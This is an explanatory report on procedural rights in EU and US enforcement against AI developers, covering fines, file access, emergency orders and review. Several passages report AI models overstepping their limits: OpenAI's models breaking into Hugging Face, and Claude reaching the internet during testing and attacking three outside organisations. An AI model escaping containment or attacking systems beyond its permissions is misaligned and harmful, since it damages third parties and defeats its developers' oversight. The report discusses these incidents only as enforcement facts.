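# Due process and independent review in enforcement against AI developers

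## Who can punish an AI developer, and what can go wrong

Due process requires a public authority to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a person's or a firm's rights or interests. In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the Constitution guarantee it. European Union law provides similar protections, called the rights of defence: the rights to know the accusation, see the evidence and reply before an adverse decision. In independent review, someone outside the authority, normally a court, later examines what the authority did.

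Both ideas are much older than AI. They now matter to companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, because in 2026 governments gained power over AI developers or found that they already had it. In June, the US Commerce Department forced two models offline with a single order. On 2 August, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the authority to fine developers of large AI models and, in serious cases, to call for a model's withdrawal from the market. Here, a sanction means any penalty or restriction a public authority imposes on a developer, such as a fine, a market ban or an exclusion from government contracts.

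### One case, from rule to appeal

Enforcement cases go through roughly the same stages in most legal systems. There is a rule, an authority investigates a suspected breach, accuses the firm and makes a decision, and the firm can appeal. The EU has an open case that has reached about the investigation stage.

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply,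 according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies then gave documents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

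Unlike an informal inquiry, a formal request for information has consequences for a firm that ignores it. Article 91 of the Act requires the Commission to state the request's legal basis and purpose, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for a false or misleading answer. If the information provided is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, with access that may extend to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour). Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with an informal "technical compliance dialogue".

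As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January.

If the case continues, the Commission will issue preliminary findings, a written statement of the infringements it suspects, and the firm may respond before any fine. The Commission could then fine the firm or close the case. It can also end the case by making the firm's own promises legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the way EU competition cases often settle. A fined firm can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

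The scope of the Act, rather than the facts, may decide this case. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers think it does not, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission will decide this first. Because it will be ruling on the limits of its own power, it has an interest in interpreting them broadly, which is a good reason for a court to have the final decision.

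### The sanctions, and who holds them

A developer can face a fine, an order to hand over information or give access to a model, a restriction or withdrawal of the model, a refusal of approval, or exclusion from public contracts. No single authority can impose all of these. As of early December 2026, the powers are divided as follows.

| Authority | What it can do to a developer |
|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Fine the provider of a general-purpose model, demand information and model access, and request the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall |
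| National market surveillance authorities in the EU | Demand documents, check AI systems and impose fines under penalty rules that each member state sets |
| National data-protection authorities in the EU | Fine a firm up to 4% of turnover, and limit or ban its use of personal data, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| US state attorneys general | Sue under state consumer-protection laws and newer state AI laws |
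| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and seek orders against them |
| US Commerce Department | Use export controls to cut off foreign access to a model |
| US Defense Department | Shut a firm out of defence contracts |

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies whether a firm breaks the substantive rules or withholds information or model access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding, but Article 101 contains no such provision. Under Article 93 the Commission may only "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that refuses faces a fine up to the same maximum.

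The European authority a developer deals with depends on the product. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the finished tools that people use, and Article 99 of the AI Act has each member state set the penalties. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model will still deal mostly with the Commission, because its AI Office also supervises systems whose provider made the underlying model. Much of the national enforcement system was slow to appear. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) counted eight of 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

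The United States had no dedicated federal AI regulator as of 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three bills in Congress that would each create one inside the Commerce Department. The closest existing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, which tests new models before release with the developers' consent but cannot punish anyone. American enforcement therefore relies on officials whose powers Congress and the states created for other purposes. A state attorney general must sue to get a penalty, so a judge hears both sides before the developer pays anything. The FTC generally cannot fine a firm for a first deceptive practice; civil penalties usually require the breach of an existing order or a specific rule.

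The Commerce Department can move much faster. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and generate cyberattack tools prompted the order, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts, so the export control temporarily took both models off the market.

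Treating access to a model as an export was also a new legal approach, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department may not have needed other departments' agreement. S&P Global reported that Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler said "is-informed" letters, which privately tell one company that extra licence requirements apply to it, need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments do review ordinary licence applications.

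Refusal of approval differs from the other powers because, on paper, almost nobody holds it over a general-purpose model. The EU does not require approval before release. Its rules for high-risk AI systems, some of which will need an outside assessor's certificate, start to apply only in December 2027. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that a US executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that government approval has become the practice anyway. One of the three bills would make it law.

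A government can punish a firm by declining to buy from it. The Defense Department went further in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### Punishing wrongly and failing to punish

Any procedure for punishing firms can go wrong in two ways. An authority can punish a developer that did nothing to deserve it, because it misread the facts, stretched the law or had a political motive. It can also fail to punish a developer that deserved it, because it lacked staff, evidence, legal power or the will to act.

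People who worry mainly about wrongful punishment tend to think about who will hold the power next. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power". Nobody can know that this is inevitable, but the June order makes the worry concrete, since one department took a product away from its users in an evening. The effects also reach beyond the firm. A group of US senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) that an opaque review process could push companies and governments towards Chinese models.

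The opposite worry is about what developers do when nobody can make them stop. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups wanted binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Their letter is advocacy and doesn't prove all its claims, but the summer's break-ins did happen, and the public record of them comes largely from what the two companies chose to disclose.

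A safeguard against punishing innocent firms can let more guilty ones escape. Suppose a regulator suspects ten developers of hiding safety failures. Eight are guilty and two are innocent, but the regulator cannot tell which. Its small team needs a month per case, so it fines all ten within the year, including the two innocent firms. Now suppose Parliament instead gives every accused firm a full hearing with witnesses. The hearings are perfectly accurate, but each takes four months, so the same team finishes only three cases a year. It fines no innocent firms, but at least five of the eight offenders go unpunished that year.

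More staff would fix this, but hiring them would be expensive, because ten hearings need forty months of work and the team has capacity for twelve. The AI Office is in a similar position. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

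Delay can also protect a guilty firm if the authority runs out of time, and the EU has rules to guard against this. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets the procedure for these cases, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. The period is also paused while a decision is before the Court, so a developer cannot avoid a fine simply by litigating until the deadline passes.

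This trade-off doesn't always hold. If a court annuls a guilty firm's fine because the authority hid a key document, the missing safeguard has caused a failure to punish. Telling a firm what it is accused of takes little effort and catches mistakes early, and a decision that survives in court is better than a quicker one that is annulled.

The two errors also differ in who complains about them. A firm that an authority wrongly punishes has lawyers and a strong reason to contest the decision. When an authority wrongly drops a case, the people whom the developer put at risk may never hear of it. The EU rules slightly reduce this imbalance. If a case began with a complaint from a downstream provider (a business that builds on the developer's model), the Commission must hear the provider before closing it. The rules on closing a case give members of the public no such right.

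### Reconsideration, judicial review and appeal on the merits

People use "appeal" loosely for several kinds of review, which protect a firm to very different degrees. A developer might, for example, be fined €100 million for failing to assess a risk.

In an internal reconsideration, the authority that made the decision reviews it again. The developer might send the Commission new evidence and persuade it to cut the fine to €80 million, since the EU's procedural rules allow for decisions "varying the original amount". This is quick and cheap, but the firm is asking officials to admit a mistake. Reconsideration can also work against the firm, because the Commission may reopen a closed case if it relied on misleading information, if the developer broke binding commitments, or if the risks from the model changed significantly. In the US, the administration reconsidered its own decision when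 it rescinded part of its June ban on Anthropic's models, as PYMNTS reported.

In judicial review, a court decides only whether the decision was lawful. It checks whether the authority had the power it used, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. US courts apply a version of this to federal agencies, called arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which they check whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation that fits its evidence. Judges may have to uphold a penalty even if they would have chosen a different one. In the example, the court might annul the whole fine because the Commission withheld an important document. The Commission could then repeat the procedure properly and impose a €100 million fine again.

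In an appeal on the merits, the reviewing body decides the question afresh, and its answer replaces the authority's. The closest thing in the AI Act is the Court of Justice's unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase fines. Even if the Court found every step of the Commission's procedure lawful, it could still lower the fine to €60 million or raise it to €130 million. A developer's lawyers will weigh the risk of an increase before they file.

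Unlimited jurisdiction covers only decisions that set a fine. A Commission measure that takes a model off the European market would get the ordinary review of lawfulness, even though losing that market could cost a developer with one main product far more than 3% of its turnover.

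## The right to know the case and answer it

Judges usually see a case only after the authority has decided it, and by then a firm may have paid the fine or lost its customers. Three rights protect the firm before the decision. Notice requires the authority to tell the firm what it suspects and which rule it thinks the firm broke, in enough detail for the firm to respond. A hearing lets the firm respond, and in legal usage it can take place entirely on paper. Access to the file lets the firm see the documents the authority has gathered, including those that help its defense.

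Notice of the case, access to the evidence and a chance to reply are each of little use without the others. Suppose a regulator tells a developer only that its model is dangerous in the hands of hackers. The developer can reply, but it has to guess what the regulator found. If the regulator adds that evaluators got the model to break into a test network in 30 of 100 attempts, the developer can at least dispute the method. If the developer also sees the logs, it may find that the evaluators had left a password in the test files in 12 of the successful attempts. It can then argue that those attempts should be excluded, which lowers the success rate from 30% to about 20% (18 of 88).

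### How much procedure is enough

Governments make too many decisions to hold a trial before each one, so courts need a way to tell how much procedure a decision calls for. The leading American test comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in Mathews v. Eldridge. Four years earlier, a state agency had reviewed George Eldridge's disability benefits, using a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It sent him a letter saying it had tentatively concluded he was no longer disabled, giving its reasons and inviting him to reply. He disputed the conclusion by letter, and the government stopped the payments. He could then ask for an in-person hearing, but claimants typically waited more than a year for the result. Eldridge sued, arguing that the hearing should come before the payments stopped.

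The Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how far more procedure would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that more procedure would cost

The Court thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. Six years earlier, in Goldberg v. Kelly, it had required an in-person hearing before officials cut off welfare, since a family on welfare might have nothing else to live on. The Court also thought hearings would do little to prevent mistakes, because disability decisions depended mostly on doctors' written reports. The statistics were less reassuring, since officials' decisions were overturned in 58.6% of the cases that claimants took to a hearing, though in only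 3.3% of all cases. Finally, hearings for everyone would have been expensive, and the government would have had to keep paying benefits in the meantime.

Courts rarely quantify these factors, but a hypothetical example shows the logic. Suppose a hearing costs a regulator €200,000 and cuts the chance of a wrongful fine from 5% to 4%. The hearing is worth holding for a €100 million fine, where it saves the firm €1 million on average, but not for a €1 million fine, where it saves €10,000.

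This way of counting treats a wrongful fine as an error, but not a wrongful acquittal. The harm from letting a guilty developer go, or from leaving a dangerous model on sale during a long hearing, counts only as part of the government's interest. The more a judge defers to the government's lawyers about that harm, the less procedure the judge will require.

Companies can rely on the test too, even when the government cites national security. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a US Navy training area in Oregon. Officials had not shown Ralls their evidence. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington applied the Eldridge factors and held that the government owed Ralls notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but could keep the classified evidence secret.

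Ralls could invoke due process because it owned the projects. American due process protections apply only when the government takes away life, liberty or property, so a firm that merely hoped to win a contract may not qualify. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, legally binding since 2009, has a lower threshold. It gives every person, including companies, the right to be heard before an EU institution takes any individual measure that would affect them adversely. It also gives them access to their own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality, and requires the institution to give reasons.

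EU law balances competing interests later, when deciding whether a right may be limited. Article 52 of the Charter permits limits on these rights if legislation provides for them and they are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. In practice, the result is often the same as under Eldridge. A European firm has a right to be heard in almost every case, but neither Article 41 nor the American test guarantees an oral hearing.

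### The Commission's procedure for fines

The European Commission turned these principles into a procedure for AI cases in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. It adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before it gained the power to fine.

Before the Commission formally starts a case by opening proceedings, it can request documents, evaluate a model and, in urgent cases, order interim measures (temporary restrictions). Officials may therefore have done much of the work by then. The regulation does not list what the Commission must tell the firm when it opens proceedings, so the firm may learn little more than that a fine is possible.

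The Commission sets out its case against a firm in preliminary findings, which Article 101 of the AI Act requires before any fine. The firm can ask to see the file only after receiving them. Until then, it answers the Commission's questions without knowing what the Commission has learned from anyone else.

Under the regulation, the firm receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the firm must name in advance, can see the whole file without redactions. They may not work for the firm or share what they read. If one of them takes a job with the firm or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, that person and the firm must tell the Commission, and that person must assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

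This arrangement makes sense because the file may contain secrets from a rival developer, an evaluation company or a customer, who would be less willing to help if the accused firm's staff could read them. But a lawyer who finds something useful in a confidential document can't just ask the client's engineers about it. The outside team has one week to request a redacted version for the firm, and the Commission grants the request only in exceptional cases, when the firm cannot properly defend itself without that version.

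Even the outside team cannot see some documents. The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission, national authorities or the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission decides on requests for access to its own file, and in exceptional circumstances it may withhold a document whose disclosure would harm its source more than it would help the defence. It may also provide redacted documents instead of the full file where full access would cause disproportionate delay.

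The firm then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or well over 30,000 words. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and their length is proportionate. The deadline is more likely to be a problem for firms than the page limit. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late, and a firm that wants an extension must ask before the deadline and give reasons.

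The rules above apply to fines. When the Commission instead asks a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, Article 94 of the AI Act applies a procedure from EU product law that gives a business at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. A firm that could lose the whole European market is therefore guaranteed less time to reply than one that faces a small fine. This seems the wrong way round, although a dangerous model may be a reason to hurry.

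### An invented case, with dates

The AI Act requires Corvane, an imaginary developer, to assess whether its advanced model can help hackers. Corvane releases the model on 1 February 2027 without doing this, and corrects the failure on 30 June 2027. Because the breach continued until 30 June, the Commission has five years from that date to impose a fine.

The five years start again on 13 September 2027, when the Commission sends Corvane a request for information; on 10 January 2028, when it demands access to the model; and on 5 June 2028, when it opens proceedings. Meanwhile an outside expert tests the model and concludes that it gives hackers serious help.

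Corvane receives the preliminary findings on Thursday 5 October 2028. The response period starts on the next working day, so the earliest deadline the Commission can set is Thursday 26 October. Corvane asks for the file immediately. It has the cited documents by 9 October, and its outside team gets the unredacted file on 12 October, two weeks before that deadline. The regulation does not pause the response period while a firm waits for documents.

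The outside team finds that the expert ran each test ten times and counted only the best result. Corvane asks for two more weeks to repeat the tests, and the Commission allows one. On 2 November Corvane files its 50 pages, with its own test logs as an annex. The Commission is not persuaded and fines the company on 14 March 2029.

Corvane sues on 14 May 2029. On 14 May 2032 the Court annuls the fine because the Commission had kept a second, more favourable evaluation out of the file. The Commission still has until at least 5 October 2036 to hear Corvane properly and fine it again, because the preliminary findings restarted the five-year limit on 5 October 2028 and the three years in court don't count. Further steps could extend that deadline, but never past 30 June 2040, which is ten years from the end of the breach plus the three years in court. If a fine finally stands, the Commission has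 a separate five years to collect it.

### No oral hearing and no hearing officer

In a competition case, where the Commission accuses a firm of joining a cartel or abusing a dominant position, Corvane could also have insisted on an oral hearing and taken its complaint about the deadline to a hearing officer.

An oral hearing in a competition case is held in private after the firm has replied in writing. The firm presents its defence, and officials from the Commission and national competition authorities can ask it questions. The hearing officer, a post the Commission created in 1982, chairs the hearing and works outside the department that investigates the case. The officer also settles disputes about deadlines and access to the file, and reports on whether the procedure respected the firm's rights. The commissioners receive that report before they decide.

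The AI regulation provides for neither. The Commission's procedures under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, its law on the largest digital gatekeepers, also lack both, so AI developers are not a special case.

| Type of case | Minimum time to reply | Right to an oral hearing | Hearing officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | 4 weeks | Yes, on request | Yes |
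| Digital Services Act | 14 days | No | No |
| Digital Markets Act | 14 days | No | No |
| Fines under the AI Act | 21 days | No | No |

The restricted access to the file also follows the two digital laws. In competition cases, by contrast, the accused firm can inspect the file itself, except for confidential and internal material. Under both digital laws, the Commission may base a decision only on objections the firm has had the chance to comment on. Neither Article 101 of the AI Act nor the implementing regulation includes this rule, although EU courts would very probably require the same thing under the Charter.

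Having a hearing officer does not guarantee a fair procedure. The Commission fined the chipmaker Qualcomm €997 million in 2018, in a competition case that had a hearing officer and the usual procedural rights. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the fine, partly because officials had failed to make proper records of meetings and calls with other companies, so Qualcomm could not see what those companies had said. The Commission had also narrowed its case between the accusation and the decision without letting Qualcomm adapt its economic analysis.

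Still, the officer gives a firm someone to complain to while mistakes in the case can be corrected. Under the AI Act, a developer that thinks the Commission is hiding a document must complain to the Commission itself or wait until it can go to court.

### Is a written reply enough for a technical dispute?

Many AI cases will depend on a model evaluation. The evaluators' choices affect the result, including how many attempts they allow, which tools they give the model and how hard they try to get its best performance. A developer may therefore reject a report's conclusion even if it accepts every number in the report.

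The Commission prefers written replies because, according to the regulation's preamble, short ones reconcile efficiency with the right to be heard. Eldridge supports this preference, since the Supreme Court thought a hearing would add little where the main evidence was a specialist's written report. Test logs are much like medical reports, because another expert can check them line by line and a persuasive speaker can't change what they contain. Large developers also have lawyers and engineers who can write an effective reply, which many of the welfare claimants in Goldberg could not have done.

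European human rights law also lets courts decide some disputes over penalties without an oral hearing. In Jussila v. Finland (2006), a taxpayer facing a surcharge of about €300 asked a court to hear the tax inspector and an expert in person. The Finnish court decided the case on written submissions, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The surcharge was small, but the judges put competition fines in the same broad class of penalties, outside the core of criminal law, where courts have more freedom to do without a hearing.

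But the written procedure lets the firm make its case only once. Corvane can argue that the expert shouldn't have counted only the best of ten results, and the Commission doesn't have to answer until the decision that imposes the fine. Ten minutes of questions would show whether the expert had a good reason for counting that way, such as that a hacker would also try ten times, or no reason at all.

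The developer may also lack its own record of the tests. Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission can require a provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluators' use of the model. This stops a firm from learning the tests and training its model to pass them, but the firm then has to rely on the evaluators' account of how they ran the tests. If part of that account is confidential, the engineers who know the model best can't read it.

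The Eldridge factors seem to favour more procedure than the regulation guarantees. The possible fine is large, evaluation methods are new and disputed, and a meeting between the expert and the firm's engineers would take a day or two. A full oral hearing is harder to justify, especially since critics of competition hearings have long complained that the commissioners who decide the case rarely attend. The regulation doesn't prevent the Commission from holding a technical meeting after the preliminary findings, but the firm can't insist on one.

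The firm can send the Commission reasoned observations arguing that an expert appointed to do the testing does not meet the AI Act's criteria, which cover expertise, independence from providers, and the ability to work accurately and objectively. To do this, it needs information about the expert. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page provides biographies and declarations of interest for members of the scientific panel, whom the Commission can appoint without a call for applications.

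The right is weak, however. If a firm objects to an expert, the Commission may end the appointment only if the firm's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria, and even then it does not have to. The regulation does not require the Commission to answer the objection or pause the evaluation. The strict standard helps prevent a developer from stalling its case by objecting to each of the few people who can evaluate the most advanced models. Requiring the Commission to answer objections in writing would add little work and would give a court a record to review later.

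Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that members of the scientific panel warned the Commission in October that leading labs were pursuing ever more powerful models with inadequate security. If the Commission appointed one of those members to evaluate a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the firm could argue that the expert had already made up their mind. That argument would probably fail under such a strict standard, and perhaps it should, since someone can hold a general view about an industry without having prejudged a particular model.

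### How far the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have gone

The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, over models that broke into outside organisations, have not reached a stage that gives a firm the right to reply. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July 2026, the day after Anthropic's disclosure, that they were in talks with both firms. At the time, the Commission could not yet demand anything from them.

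The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose company represents model providers. MLex (2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30 companies worldwide, so the requests went beyond the two firms. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes questions to leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about their extra duties.

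The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a competition lawyer. Under competition law, a firm may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Act does not let developers decline.

Accounts differ on when the requests went out. Stanciuc dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October and writes that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office sent its requests on the advice of the scientific panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October. But Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was already describing the first requests in her opening remarks to that meeting. The most likely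 reading is that the Commission sent a general round of requests in August and a more specific round to the two firms later, but the public record doesn't confirm this.

The Commission had still not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although Punto Informatico reported an investigation in its headline and there is one in the everyday sense. Neither firm has received preliminary findings, so neither can demand to see the file. The firms know what the Commission has asked but not what it suspects. If it does open proceedings, it has until July 2036 at the latest to act on conduct that ended in July 2026, not counting any time in court.

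### What the firms would have to answer

The most obvious defence is the research exemption, which covers testing and development until a model is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this settles the matter. In comments to Euronews that Bot Mutiny reproduces, he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a model into service.

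On the other side, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that is of limited help because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to attack strangers.

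The Commission has offered more than one way around the exemption:

- In September it told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.
- In October an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a lab.
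- The third route is the one that Bloomberg's sources gave, a failure of risk assessment.

Each theory calls for a different defence. If internal use is enough, the firms would need to show how their own staff used the models. If the effect on the EU market matters, the evidence would concern Hugging Face's European customers, whom the OpenAI incident affected, according to Euronews. If the alleged breach is a failure of risk assessment, the evidence would be what the firms wrote down before the tests. Vague preliminary findings that shifted between the three theories would leave the firms to guess which case to answer. If the Commission accused a firm on one theory and fined it on another, the firm would have a good argument for annulment, much as Qualcomm did.

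The firms could also complain that they had no fair warning of the rule itself. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify the exemption as soon as possible, and said that judging each incident separately "is not enough for legal certainty". He doesn't support the exemption's broadest reading, since he thinks the Act would need updating if it didn't cover escapes. The firms' complaint is weaker on the facts than on the law, because developers didn't need guidance from the Commission to know that their models shouldn't break into other companies' computers.

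Timing may be the firms' better defence. Both disclosed their breaches in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. Article 49 of the Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place, and EU courts extend that principle to administrative fines. The Commission could answer that a failure to assess risk continued after 2 August, or rely on later conduct. In early September, MLex reported another incident, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website.

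Signing voluntary commitments could also matter, but only for the size of a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta did not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Article 101, as published by the European Commission, requires officials to take commitments under such codes into account when setting a fine. The signatories could present their signatures as evidence of good faith, though the Commission could reply that they broke written promises.

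## Emergency orders made before a hearing

Sometimes an authority can't wait for the accused firm's reply, because the danger is too close or a warning would defeat the order's purpose. For example, EU governments can freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank accounts without notice, because the group would otherwise move the money.

American courts accept emergency orders if a hearing follows soon. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut a coal mine at once if it posed an immediate danger. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. The shutdown expired after 30 days unless officials had held a hearing, after which the operator could go to court.

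Without a prompt hearing, an emergency order can become the final penalty. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), the Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing. It still found a violation of due process because state law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

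The mining law has the safeguards that a fair emergency power needs: a stated danger that a judge can check, a time limit, a prompt hearing and a quick route to court. Stating the danger matters because officials can claim urgency that doesn't exist. In 2026 a US judge found that no urgency justified the Defense Department's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk without prior notice.

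### The Commission's power to stop a model

In an emergency, the European Commission can order interim measures against a provider of general-purpose models, including keeping a model off the market. This power is in Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

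The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first examination, although a full inquiry might clear the firm. This is a fairly low standard of proof. In a 1992 competition case brought by the French television channel La Cinq, the EU's General Court held that the Commission could not insist on a clear and flagrant breach before considering interim measures.

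An emergency order requires both a breach of the rules and a danger. It is not available against a developer that has followed the rules, even if its model is dangerous, or for a breach that endangers nobody, such as a missing copyright policy.

On a literal reading, the Commission can use Article 5(3) only before it opens proceedings. It has not opened any against OpenAI or Anthropic, so the power is available against both firms until it does.

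When the Commission consulted on its draft, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called this limit "an arbitrary constraint" in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Uuk also asked the Commission to confirm that the power covers models already on sale. The Commission made neither change. After the consultation, it did raise the minimum time to answer preliminary findings to 21 days, from the 14 reported in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

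The European Commission's AI regulation sets no maximum duration for an emergency order and no date for a hearing or for reviewing whether the danger has passed. By contrast, under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can order interim measures only as part of proceedings, and only for a specified period.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | When it hears the firm | Time limit |
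|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation, Article 5(3) | Before proceedings open | The article doesn't provide for a hearing | None stated |
| AI Act, Article 93 | At any stage | At least 10 working days to reply first, or afterwards if urgent | None stated |
| Competition law, Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 | After formally accusing the firm | Before the order, with at least a week to reply | A specified period, which the Commission can renew |

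### How competition law does it

In 2019 the Commission ordered interim measures against Broadcom, its first use of them in a competition case in 18 years. Broadcom sells chips for television set-top boxes and modems, and the Commission suspected it of using its contracts to discourage manufacturers from buying from rivals. The Commission feared that competitors would leave the market before it could finish an ordinary investigation.

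On 26 June 2019 the Commission opened proceedings and sent Broadcom its objections. Broadcom replied, and on 16 October the Commission ordered it to stop applying the disputed terms in its contracts with six manufacturers. The order was to last up to three years. Broadcom challenged the order in court, but it settled with the Commission in October 2020 by making binding commitments, so the judges never ruled on it.

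Broadcom was heard before the order, knew when the order would end, and kept selling chips. But the procedure took 16 weeks, which would be of little use against a model that could help hackers this month. The Commission needs a faster procedure for AI, but that need does not explain why it left out the end date.

### Article 93 and the right to a late hearing

Article 93 of the AI Act is the slower and better-established route. It lets the Commission request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or withdraw its model. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, but it doesn't have to.

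Officials sometimes describe this power more strongly than the Act does. On 11 September 2026, asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission's AI Act help desk describes it as a power to request that the provider take these steps. A firm that can be fined for refusing may see little difference, but the distinction matters a great deal to the legal argument about Article 5(3).

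Article 94 gives providers the product-law rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the firm how to challenge it. If urgency rules out a hearing beforehand, the authority must hear the firm as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

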